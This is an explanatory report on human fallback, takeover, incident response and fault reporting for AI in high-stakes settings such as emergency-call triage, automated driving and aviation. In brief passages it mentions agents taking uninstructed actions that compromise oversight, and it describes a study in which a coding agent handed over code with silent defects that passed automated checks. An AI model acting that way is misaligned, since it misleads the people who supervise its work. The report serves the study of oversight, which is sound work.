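# Human fallback, incident response and fault reporting for AI systems in high-stakes use

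## What would the three duties require?

Human fallback, incident response and fault reporting are duties that a law, a regulator or a contract can place on organisations whose AI systems could seriously harm people by failing. Human fallback means the people, tools and procedures that can keep a service going, or make it safe, when the AI system fails or someone switches it off. An incident-response plan is a written and rehearsed procedure for detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from incidents. Fault reporting means telling someone outside the organisation, usually a regulator, about important defects. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have imposed versions of these duties for decades, but lawmakers began writing them into AI rules only in the 2020s and have done so unevenly.

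The duties can fall on the provider or the deployer. The provider, usually called a "developer" in US state laws, develops the AI system or puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a hospital or a power company, uses the system in its own work.

### An ambulance centre

Suppose an ambulance centre has bought an AI system to rank emergency calls. The software transcribes what the caller says, estimates how urgent the case is and puts the call in one of four classes. The classes determine the order in which crews go out. A call-taker talks to the caller throughout and can change the class.

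The centre is invented, but it closely resembles a real case. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reported that the Seattle Fire Department has used software from the Danish company Corti during live calls since December 2023. The software analyses every 911 medical call and shows the dispatcher a prompt when a call seems suitable for a nurse-staffed phone line instead of an immediate ambulance. The dispatcher decides, and the department does not penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt. In a Corti news release, the department's medical director credited the software with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line; the department later corrected the figure to 32%. Callers who end up on that line can wait hours for an ambulance, so a dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt could delay an ambulance that is needed immediately. The medical director has said that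 more serious calls are the next step.

The Scottish Ambulance Service's *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial* was more cautious. For four months from April 2025, Corti's model was to learn from copies of 999 calls while call handlers worked as before. The service took this approach partly because the words patients use do not always match how ill they are, and Scottish callers have their own dialects and phrases.

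A fault of that kind could reach the invented centre through an update that the provider installs on a Friday. The new version ranks most calls slightly better than the old one, but it ranks callers too low if they use a regional description of a heart attack, such as a weight or a squeezing, without the word "pain". On Saturday evening a sixty-year-old man calls and describes his symptoms this way, and the software places him behind eleven other people.

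The centre would have to have done most of what the duties require before Friday. The fallback needs question cards for ranking calls by hand, a queue screen that works without the AI, and enough people on a Saturday shift who have used both recently. The response plan has to specify who may turn the ranking off at nine in the evening without first finding a director, how much evidence that person needs, and who rings the provider. For later reports to be more than anecdotes, the centre must already be keeping each call's audio, the classes given by the software and the call-taker, and the software version.

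On the Saturday, the call-taker hears how the man is breathing and moves him up the queue. If the call-taker does nothing more, one patient is safe but the fault remains. In a fuller response, the call-taker also tells the shift lead, who finds two similar calls since Friday and switches the ranking off. Staff then manually re-rank everyone still waiting, and someone phones the provider.

Over the following days the centre reviews every low-ranked call since the update for patients who came to harm. The provider looks for the cause and warns the other centres that run the same version. A report goes to the regulator, and the centre has to decide what evidence would justify switching the ranking back on. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US agencies for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents, sorts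 such work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The stages fit the ambulance centre well enough, except that it has to call the provider before recovery is over, because other centres are using the same version that night.

### Oversight, off switches and fallback

The call-taker who moved the man up the queue was exercising human oversight, which means supervising an AI system while it works, including being able to override or stop it. Seattle's dispatchers can also override their system, but doing so protects only the patient on that call, and only if someone does it. The White House's non-binding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights describes a patient whose medication history was confused with her dog's by the hospital's software. Even after she found the explanation, her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

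An off switch is cruder. It stops the system, which is enough for some machines. A self-driving car, for example, can pull off the road and wait. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning a condition that the system can enter without human help and in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. An ambulance centre has no equivalent. When the shift lead turns off the software's ranking, calls keep coming in, and a patient in cardiac arrest could be in the middle of a queue of forty callers ordered by arrival. The centre therefore needs a fallback, which is another way to rank the calls. The transfer of the job from the software to the staff is called a takeover.

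PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, made the same distinction in evidence to the British Parliament on a cyber security bill. It asked for the technical means to disable an AI system and, separately, for a "degraded mode" in which essential functions continue without it. As an example, it cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency services. The group acknowledged that AI had no part in that failure. The case is still evidence of what happens to organisations that lose a shared system of any kind and have nothing to switch to.

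The White House used "fallback" in a somewhat different sense, to mean someone a person affected by a decision can turn to when an automated system gets it wrong. Its conditions also apply here. The fallback should have enough trained staff, the organisation should maintain it for as long as the automated system is in use, and in time-critical settings it should be available at once, like a building manager who can open the door when the card reader fails. But in the White House's version, the affected person starts the fallback. Here the centre has to start it, because a man having a heart attack cannot appeal against his place in a queue he does not know exists.

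The fallback will not necessarily match the AI on an ordinary day, and it can make mistakes. *InTriage*, by He, Lin and colleagues, attributes the high rates of over- and under-ranking in existing telephone triage to incomplete information, communication barriers and manual mistakes. Danish research that Beekman cites found that Corti's software could detect cardiac arrest in emergency calls faster than human dispatchers, though with more false positives. A shift lead who turns off a system with one dangerous blind spot may therefore slow the detection of cardiac arrests until it is back on. Turning it off can still be the right decision, but either choice could put patients at risk.

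The more of the job the software does, the harder it is to provide a fallback. If Seattle lost its pop-up prompts, dispatchers would presumably follow their protocol without them, as they did before December 2023. But the department also rebuilt its call-taking process around custom Corti software in about 2019, and losing that would be harder to work around. In the invented centre, the AI orders the whole queue, so the fallback has to do the same.

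### Which uses count as high-stakes

"High-stakes" is an everyday term for settings where people can lose their lives, health, livelihood or rights if something fails. "High-risk" is a legal category, most prominently in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. The European Commission's *High-risk use cases in certain sensitive areas* lists eight such areas. One is critical infrastructure, where AI acts as a safety component in, for example, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. Annex III of the Act also covers AI that assesses people for public benefits, scores their credit, prices their life or health insurance, or ranks their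 emergency calls.

The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that emergency calls are on that list because errors in handling them can affect critical situations for people's life, health and property. Software that flags a possibly life-threatening call is high-risk even if the call-taker makes the decision, but software that only transcribes a call on a bad line is not. On that reading, the invented centre's system is clearly high-risk. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024), written for the emergency services, called the resulting obligations "relatively light" and mostly covered by existing processes, but warned that monitoring, testing and documentation would take real work.

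High-risk uses are not always urgent. A bank can often correct a wrong credit score the following week, though the delay does the applicant some harm, while the ambulance centre has only minutes. Both uses fall in the same legal category, but a fallback that is adequate for the bank, such as a form and a case officer, would be too slow to help the man on the phone.

### What one fault can turn into

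A fault is a defect or wrong behaviour in a system, whether or not it has caused harm. The update's blind spot is a fault from the moment the provider installs it, and what follows depends on who rings and who answers:

- Nobody uses the regional phrase that week. Nothing happens.
- A caller uses it about a pulled muscle. The low class happens to be correct, and again there is nothing to notice.
- The man with the heart attack rings, and the call-taker moves him up in time. This is a near miss, an event that could readily have become an incident but did not.
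- The same man rings on a busier night. The call-taker accepts the class, and he dies waiting. This is an incident, an event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit set on it.

The software is equally defective in all four cases. Counting only deaths and injuries partly measures luck and partly how alert the call-takers were.

Official definitions differ on how much of this they cover. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, proposes separating attacks on AI systems from incidents that come from misuse or malfunction. Its working definition for attacks includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system. The definition for malfunctions, which include operational failures in critical infrastructure, requires that the AI caused harm, so read literally it excludes near misses. The EU defines a "serious incident" as an incident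 or malfunction that leads to one of a list of grave harms, which would probably cover the death but not the rescue. A bad ranking does not fit the US agencies' definition of a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

These definitions broadly describe a fault important enough that someone outside the organisation should be told about it. This report calls that a "material fault", which is a working term and not a statutory one. The blind spot would probably qualify on Friday night, even before anyone had phoned.

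### What the provider and the deployer can each know

After the near miss, the centre knows what the man said, when the ambulance reached him and perhaps what the hospital found. It does not know why the software ranked him low, or whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. The provider knows what changed in the update and which other centres run it, but it does not know that a man with a heart attack was twelfth in the queue unless the centre tells it.

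Suppose, for illustration, that the fault misplaces one call in 50,000. A centre that takes 100,000 calls a year would have two such errors. If staff recognise one in five as a ranking error, they would notice one every two and a half years, which is too few for a manager to see a pattern. Twenty such centres would together notice eight a year, all after the same update and with the same phrase. Only someone who receives reports from many centres could see that pattern.

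That assumes the deployer is looking for problems. Beekman found that the Seattle department had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers, and that the city was not tracking how long people on the nurse line waited for ambulances. Callers might have supplied some of the missing information, but nobody had told them that software was analysing their calls, so a patient sent to the wrong place would have had no reason to suspect the software. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents, but the time limit can start when the deployer becomes aware of one. If the deployer is slow to tell the provider, the provider could have little time left to report.

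### Why each duty needs the others

A fallback only helps once somebody notices that it is needed, and reports from one deployer can help the others notice. In the example, a call-taker noticed by listening to the call. If another centre had reported the fault on Friday night and the provider had passed the report on, the shift lead could have switched to manual ranking before the man called.

The response plan, in turn, needs a fallback to switch to. PauseAI UK argues that an operator that can disable a misbehaving system but cannot run the service without it will tend to leave it on, because switching it off causes a certain and visible breakdown, while waiting risks only a possible harm. The group gave no cases of operators doing this. Still, it is easy to imagine the shift lead, with good evidence, full authority and an unsorted queue of forty, leaving the system on for another hour.

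The duties can also work against each other. Harm usually triggers a report, so good oversight and a good fallback can leave faults unreported by preventing harm. A call-taker who corrects the ranking without reporting it saves the patient but leaves no record of the fault. PauseAI UK also objected that the bill's reporting criteria were based on effects, such as the number of users affected and the length of the disruption. One wrongly ranked call would score very low on both. Its proposed amendment would have made a new kind of AI failure count towards an incident's significance even where someone had prevented the damage.

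## How does a task pass from an AI system to a person?

When the shift lead at the ambulance centre switches off the ranking, the software stops immediately, but the staff need longer to start doing its job. Somebody has to detect the problem and alert a person who can act on it. That person has to understand the situation, decide what to do and do it. The takeover protects people only if all these steps fit into the time before harm:

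*time before harm > time to detect + alert + understand + decide + act*

Time is counted from when the fault takes effect, even if nobody notices it until later. For the man with the heart attack, that is when the software puts him in the wrong class.

### From detection to action

A crash is easy to detect because the screen freezes. A wrong ranking of calls looks the same as a right one, so the centre depends on a call-taker listening closely or on routine checks of a sample of calls to catch it. The alert then has to reach someone with the authority to act. A shift lead who has not been following the queue needs time to work out whether the fault affects one call or all of them. The decision can be quick if the response plan already specifies who may make it and on what evidence. Once the system is off, staff still have to open the manual screen, find the question cards and start asking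 questions.

The call-taker who moves one patient up the queue might go through all five steps in a minute, because they are already on the phone with the patient. Taking over the whole ranking is slower. Suppose the shift lead hears about the fault two minutes after the call begins, spends six minutes finding the two similar calls and one minute deciding, and the staff then need five minutes to set up. They would start ranking calls by hand fourteen minutes after the call began, which is probably fine for a broken wrist but far too late for a cardiac arrest. The centre therefore needs a quick takeover for the patient on the line as well as the slower one for everyone who calls afterwards.

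### Which design suits which task

A designer can shorten the steps of a handover or lengthen the time before harm occurs. The most direct way to shorten the steps is to keep an operator ready to take over within seconds. This suits work that cannot safely pause and that one person can do with the controls at hand, such as driving on a motorway. However, an operator who has had nothing to do for an hour may have lost track of the situation. The organisation also has to pay for the time the operator spends waiting.

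A machine that can stop safely can do so and wait for human help. For example, a faulty lift can stop at a floor and open its doors, after which a technician can safely take an hour to arrive. This design suits machines that can be out of action for a while without harming anyone.

A service that cannot pause, like the ambulance centre, may need a manual process running alongside the automated one at all times. The Scottish ambulance trial did this in full, so callers would have lost nothing if the model had failed. Few organisations will pay for a complete duplicate once they rely on the software. A cheaper option is for staff to rank one call in ten by hand on every shift, which takes 24 minutes of work an hour at 60 calls an hour and four minutes a call. This keeps staff in practice, and they might also catch a bad update sooner if they compare their rankings with the software's.

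Human review of a contested decision, such as a refused loan or benefit, suits harms that develop slowly. The applicant must notice the problem and report it, and a case officer then reviews the decision. This design fails people who do not realise that software made the decision, and it does not help when nobody can undo the harm.

Some systems combine designs. Automated cars that still need a driver rely first on a waiting operator and enter a safe state if the operator does not respond. Engineers and regulators have specified this combination in unusual detail.

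### What the driving standard means by "fallback"

The vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard better known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The important boundary for takeovers is between Levels 3 and 4, because only a Level 3 system needs a person who can take over. At both levels the system does all the driving within set limits, such as traffic jams on motorways or the centre of one city.

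In J3016, "fallback" is the response when a failure stops the system from driving reliably or when the car leaves the conditions the system can handle. A person performing the fallback can either drive on or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which the standard defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A system performing the fallback has to reach that condition itself.

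J3016 treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A Level 3 system may drive well through a traffic jam but be unable to get past a crash scene. At such a scene, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for "at least several seconds", and the driver steers around the wreckage without stopping. If the driver does nothing for too long, the vehicle may make a controlled stop in its path. The standard calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it as fallback. A Level 4 car with a similar fault might switch on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and summon help. Its designers may even prevent the passenger from taking over, because a sudden human takeover can raise the risk of a crash.

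Level 3 therefore assumes that the person is ready to take over. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated mobility, describes someone who is qualified and able to drive and is receptive to the system's requests. J3016 assigns roles according to the system's design, so a driver who has fallen asleep still counts as the fallback user.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

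*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives numbers in place of "several seconds", which is too vague for a regulator who has to approve a car. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on roads where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic and pedestrians and cyclists are banned. It has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties.

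The system hands over through a "transition demand", a request for the driver to resume control. The sequence runs as follows:

- **At the start**, the car gives a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. It cuts off films and anything else unrelated to driving on its built-in screens, and it keeps driving.
- **Within 4 seconds**, the warning escalates. Unless the car is standing still, the escalated warning must include something the driver can feel.
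- **After 10 seconds at the earliest**, if the driver has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

The regulation also covers a driver who never responds. Before a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop by itself before reaching it. At the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Stopping at the normal braking limit takes another nine seconds and roughly 160 metres. Unless the car slows down earlier, it has to issue the demand at least 520 metres before the exit.

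For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the system has no such margin and must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, because no driver could complete the five steps in time. After a severe failure, it may also start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting the ten seconds.

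The car checks throughout that someone is there to respond. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second. An ambulance centre could similarly check at the start of each shift that enough people who can rank calls by hand are in the building.

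Ten seconds may not be enough for a particular driver to understand the traffic around the car, and experiments are needed to find out. The system gives the driver at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. It is designed to stop because some drivers will not take over in time.

### Is a stopped car a safe car?

Under J3016, a Level 4 system may reach its minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path. A 2022 article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society objected that this makes the definition nearly empty. If the condition is whatever state a system can reach with its remaining abilities, every system that can reliably stop reaches it, and the difference between Levels 3 and 4 disappears.

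The article proposed separating the stop a system can attain from the stop people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the best attainable stop and all that people should expect. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors on a car that can still move, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but it is still a failure because the car and the road would have allowed a better stop. The article conceded that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the car, since a part such as the brake actuator could belong to either.

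The distinction is also useful outside driving. An ambulance centre with two trained people on shift can do only what two people can do. If a rule accepts that as the fallback, a centre can lower the standard by cutting staff, whereas under a rule based on what callers need, an understaffed shift would count as a failure.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for automated driving that still distinguish cars that need a fallback user from cars that do not. If the fallback user is missing or unresponsive, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software.

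### When one person has to take over many tasks

A car with a driver has one person for one task, but in most other services a few people back up a system that handles many tasks at once, so a task may have to wait until someone is free. This wait belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality and can easily exceed all the other terms combined.

Suppose the ambulance centre receives 60 calls an hour and ranking one by hand takes four minutes. Ranking them all would keep four people fully busy, but since the software arrived, the centre has kept only two people on shift who can do it. They get through 30 calls an hour, so the queue of unranked calls grows by one every two minutes and reaches ten after 20 minutes.

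Four more staff then arrive. Six people can rank 90 calls an hour, which is 30 more than come in, so the queue takes another 20 minutes to clear. Over the whole 40 minutes, 40 people call and wait five minutes on average. If only two extra staff had come, the centre would have had four people, enough to keep up with new calls but not to clear the backlog. The queue would have stayed at ten, and every new caller would have waited ten minutes.

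The example also starts with nobody waiting. If 40 callers ranked by the faulty software were still waiting for ambulances, re-ranking them would add 160 minutes of work, assuming each took as long as a new call. The six staff have only two people's worth of time to spare, so this would take them another 80 minutes. In practice they would probably skim the list for the most worrying cases first, which is quicker but misses some.

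Real queues are worse than this, because the arithmetic assumes that calls arrive exactly one minute apart. If callers ring independently, a 20-minute period that brings 20 calls on average will bring 25 or more about one time in six, and the queue will then be at least 15 calls long instead of 10. Quiet spells do not make up for busy ones, because staff cannot use their idle time to rank calls that have not come in yet.

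If calls were evenly spaced, four staff would just keep up and five would have time to spare, but with random arrivals four would fall further and further behind. The standard formula for such queues, Erlang C, assumes that calls arrive independently and vary randomly in length. With five staff, it gives an average wait of 2.2 minutes, and more than half of callers have to wait. A sixth person cuts the average wait to about 34 seconds, though a manager who looks only at average workload would probably think that person unnecessary.

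Even the formula is optimistic for a fallback, because it assumes that calls are independent. A storm that takes down the centre's software could also injure people across the city, so calls would increase just when the centre had lost its main tool.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars stopping abruptly at dead traffic lights, some with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopping in the middle of the intersection, where other cars had to swerve around them.

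Three days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car that was uncertain how to proceed could also send a "confirmation check", which a remote operator answered (Hoodline, 2025). The car still does the driving, so this is less than a takeover, but it needs the answer in time. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed responses and in some cases added to the congestion. Waymo attributed most of the gridlock to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals.

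Waymo's account does not say how many requests there were, how many people answered them or how long the delays lasted, so an outsider cannot repeat the ambulance calculation for the fleet. The cause of the delays is clear enough, though. On an ordinary day, uncertain cars are scattered across the city and send requests at different times, so a small team can serve many of them. The power cut made many cars uncertain about the same thing at once. Waymo said its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. It had introduced the procedure as a precaution during early deployment, and by that December its fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles across five metropolitan areas, according to a Reuters report that LexisNexis (2025) reposted.

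The stops also show that the idea of a safe state is incomplete. J3016 defines the minimal risk condition by the risk of a crash. A stationary car with its hazard lights on may well meet that standard, but it can still block an ambulance. If dozens of cars stop in the same hour, stopping may be reasonable for each car but bad for the city. Under the Stanford article's test, stopping in the middle of an intersection that other drivers could get through would probably count as a failure of the driving system.

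As the outage went on and city officials urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended its service. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards, the company said it would give the whole fleet more information about regional outages, so that cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also said it would revise its emergency procedures in coordination with the mayor's team and update its training for first responders. It had already trained more than 25,000 of them.

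Only the first of these changes directly addresses the backlog, by cutting the number of requests. Waymo did not announce any additional remote staff. Fewer requests should mean shorter waits, but they also mean fewer human checks at intersections where road users behave unpredictably. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage alone, but the evidence would be stronger if Waymo had published how many of them went ahead without a person's confirmation.

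City officials sharply criticized the stalled cars, Hoodline reported. The pressure grew after Waymo cars stalled in holiday traffic the following Fourth of July. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for tighter rules during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). First responders complained of blocked emergency routes, and a city supervisor proposed fines, according to ABC7's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Later that month, Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, described proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis out of first responders' way.

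Information about power cuts would help with only some of the events that disrupt many cars at once. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) relayed a local blog's report that several Waymo cars stalled in flooded streets in November 2026. The water was up to three feet deep in places, so a careful human driver might have stopped too.

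After the power cut, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, two engineers who study the safety of automated vehicles, told Reuters that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure they can cope when many cars fail at once. Koopman called the outage "a shot across the bow" and warned that the same failure during an earthquake would have caused real trouble. A regulator issuing such a permit could ask how many requests the fleet would send if every traffic light in the city went out, how many people would be on shift to answer them, and how long the last car to get an answer would block the road.

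## How well do people take over when automation fails?

Six people on shift can clear the ambulance centre's queue only if they can still rank calls well by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why taking over manually may get harder as automation improves. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including unforeseen breakdowns. The automation also takes over the routine work that kept the operator in practice.

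Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator could move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while someone out of practice would overshoot, correct and overshoot again. The out-of-practice operator would then struggle to tell whether a swinging gauge reflected the original fault or their own corrections. People are also slower to recall knowledge they seldom use. Operators need a picture of the plant's current state too, and this takes time to build, so some came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. A person who suddenly has to take over starts without that picture, in a situation that calls for more skill than usual.

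Having operators watch the automation does little to help. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. A manager could make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

The paper based its argument on other people's studies. Among other concerns, it warned that the first supervisors of automated plants could rely on their experience of running them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. At the ambulance centre, the shift lead may have ranked thousands of calls before the software arrived, while someone who joined last year might never have ranked one alone.

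### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study timed how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a hazard. The average was 2.72 seconds, well below the ten seconds that the UN rules allow.

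Takeover times depended heavily on conditions. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer than those who were not. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. In a handful of studies, they responded about 1.4 seconds faster to warnings with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Drivers also took longer when they were given more time. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they waited almost 20 seconds on average, so a slow takeover does not necessarily mean that the driver was unable to respond faster.

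Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), which shares two authors with the review of those studies, adds that averages hide individuals who took much longer, and that collisions come from the extremes. If takeovers average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow the lopsided (log-normal) curve typical of reaction times, about one driver in 50 would need more than seven seconds. In 10,000 handovers, about 27 drivers would miss a ten-second limit, so the car still has to be able to stop itself.

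Martens and Zhang also noted that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds and steer into the next lane without looking. Takeover time records when the driver reaches the "act" step, which may happen before the driver has finished the "understand" step.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

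Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent readings, the autopilot and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. One co-pilot announced almost at once that he had the controls, which would count as an excellent takeover by the measure used in the driving studies.

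The crew did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to set a known nose angle and engine thrust and wait. The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. A stall warning sounded, at one point for 54 seconds without a break. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling back on the stick.

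The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and faced warnings and readings that seemed to contradict each other. Nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

The design of the stall warning made the situation harder to understand. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data behind the warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The co-pilots also had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

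The problem was detected and the crew alerted within seconds, and a person was holding the controls throughout. But the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing, and every action they based on the wrong explanation made the situation worse. A fallback test that measured only how soon someone takes the controls would have passed this crew. One accident cannot establish how often this happens, and the BEA also looked at earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, whose crews had kept control.

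### When there is no alarm

The faulty update at the ambulance centre triggers no alarm, so the staff have to doubt an answer that looks normal. People are often bad at this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on automation bias among doctors.

In one experiment in the review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The size of the drop would probably differ in a clinic, where real products are wrong much less often and patients' treatment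 depends on the answers.

A smaller experiment is closer to the ambulance fault, in which the software fails to flag an urgent case. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they detected a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI. The absence of a prompt seems to have reassured them.

These findings don't show that people do worse with AI overall. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviewed, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. An ambulance centre could likewise rank calls better on average with its software but worse on the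 calls the software gets wrong, such as the one about the man with the heart attack.

### Supervising AI agents

Researchers have recently studied the same question with AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

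Participants handed over the defective code in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones, though skilled programmers did better than beginners. People who caught the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so the figures do not prove that working more slowly would have helped.

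In two other tasks, the checks failed visibly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately afterwards, but 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the drop fits Bainbridge's account of vigilance. For the ambulance centre, this suggests that call-takers would be alert on the Sunday after the fault but perhaps not by the following weekend.

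A better display may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) redesigned the screen people use to check a web-browsing agent's work. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old design. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps behind it looked reasonable.

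These are small laboratory studies with tasks that the researchers made up. Participants had no callers waiting and no supervisor asking about a long queue. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of working software developers, criticised the field for relying on artificial checking tasks or on theory. Even so, the results agree with older findings from medicine that people tend to follow a plausible wrong answer and that their confidence gives little indication that they have done so.

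### Do skills fade?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to detect adenomas. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors did some examinations with it and some without.

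In the three months before the AI was introduced, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years.

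The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a heavier workload might explain the result. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

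The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates had been partly due to chance. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than before, though not significantly. A heavier workload could have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI.

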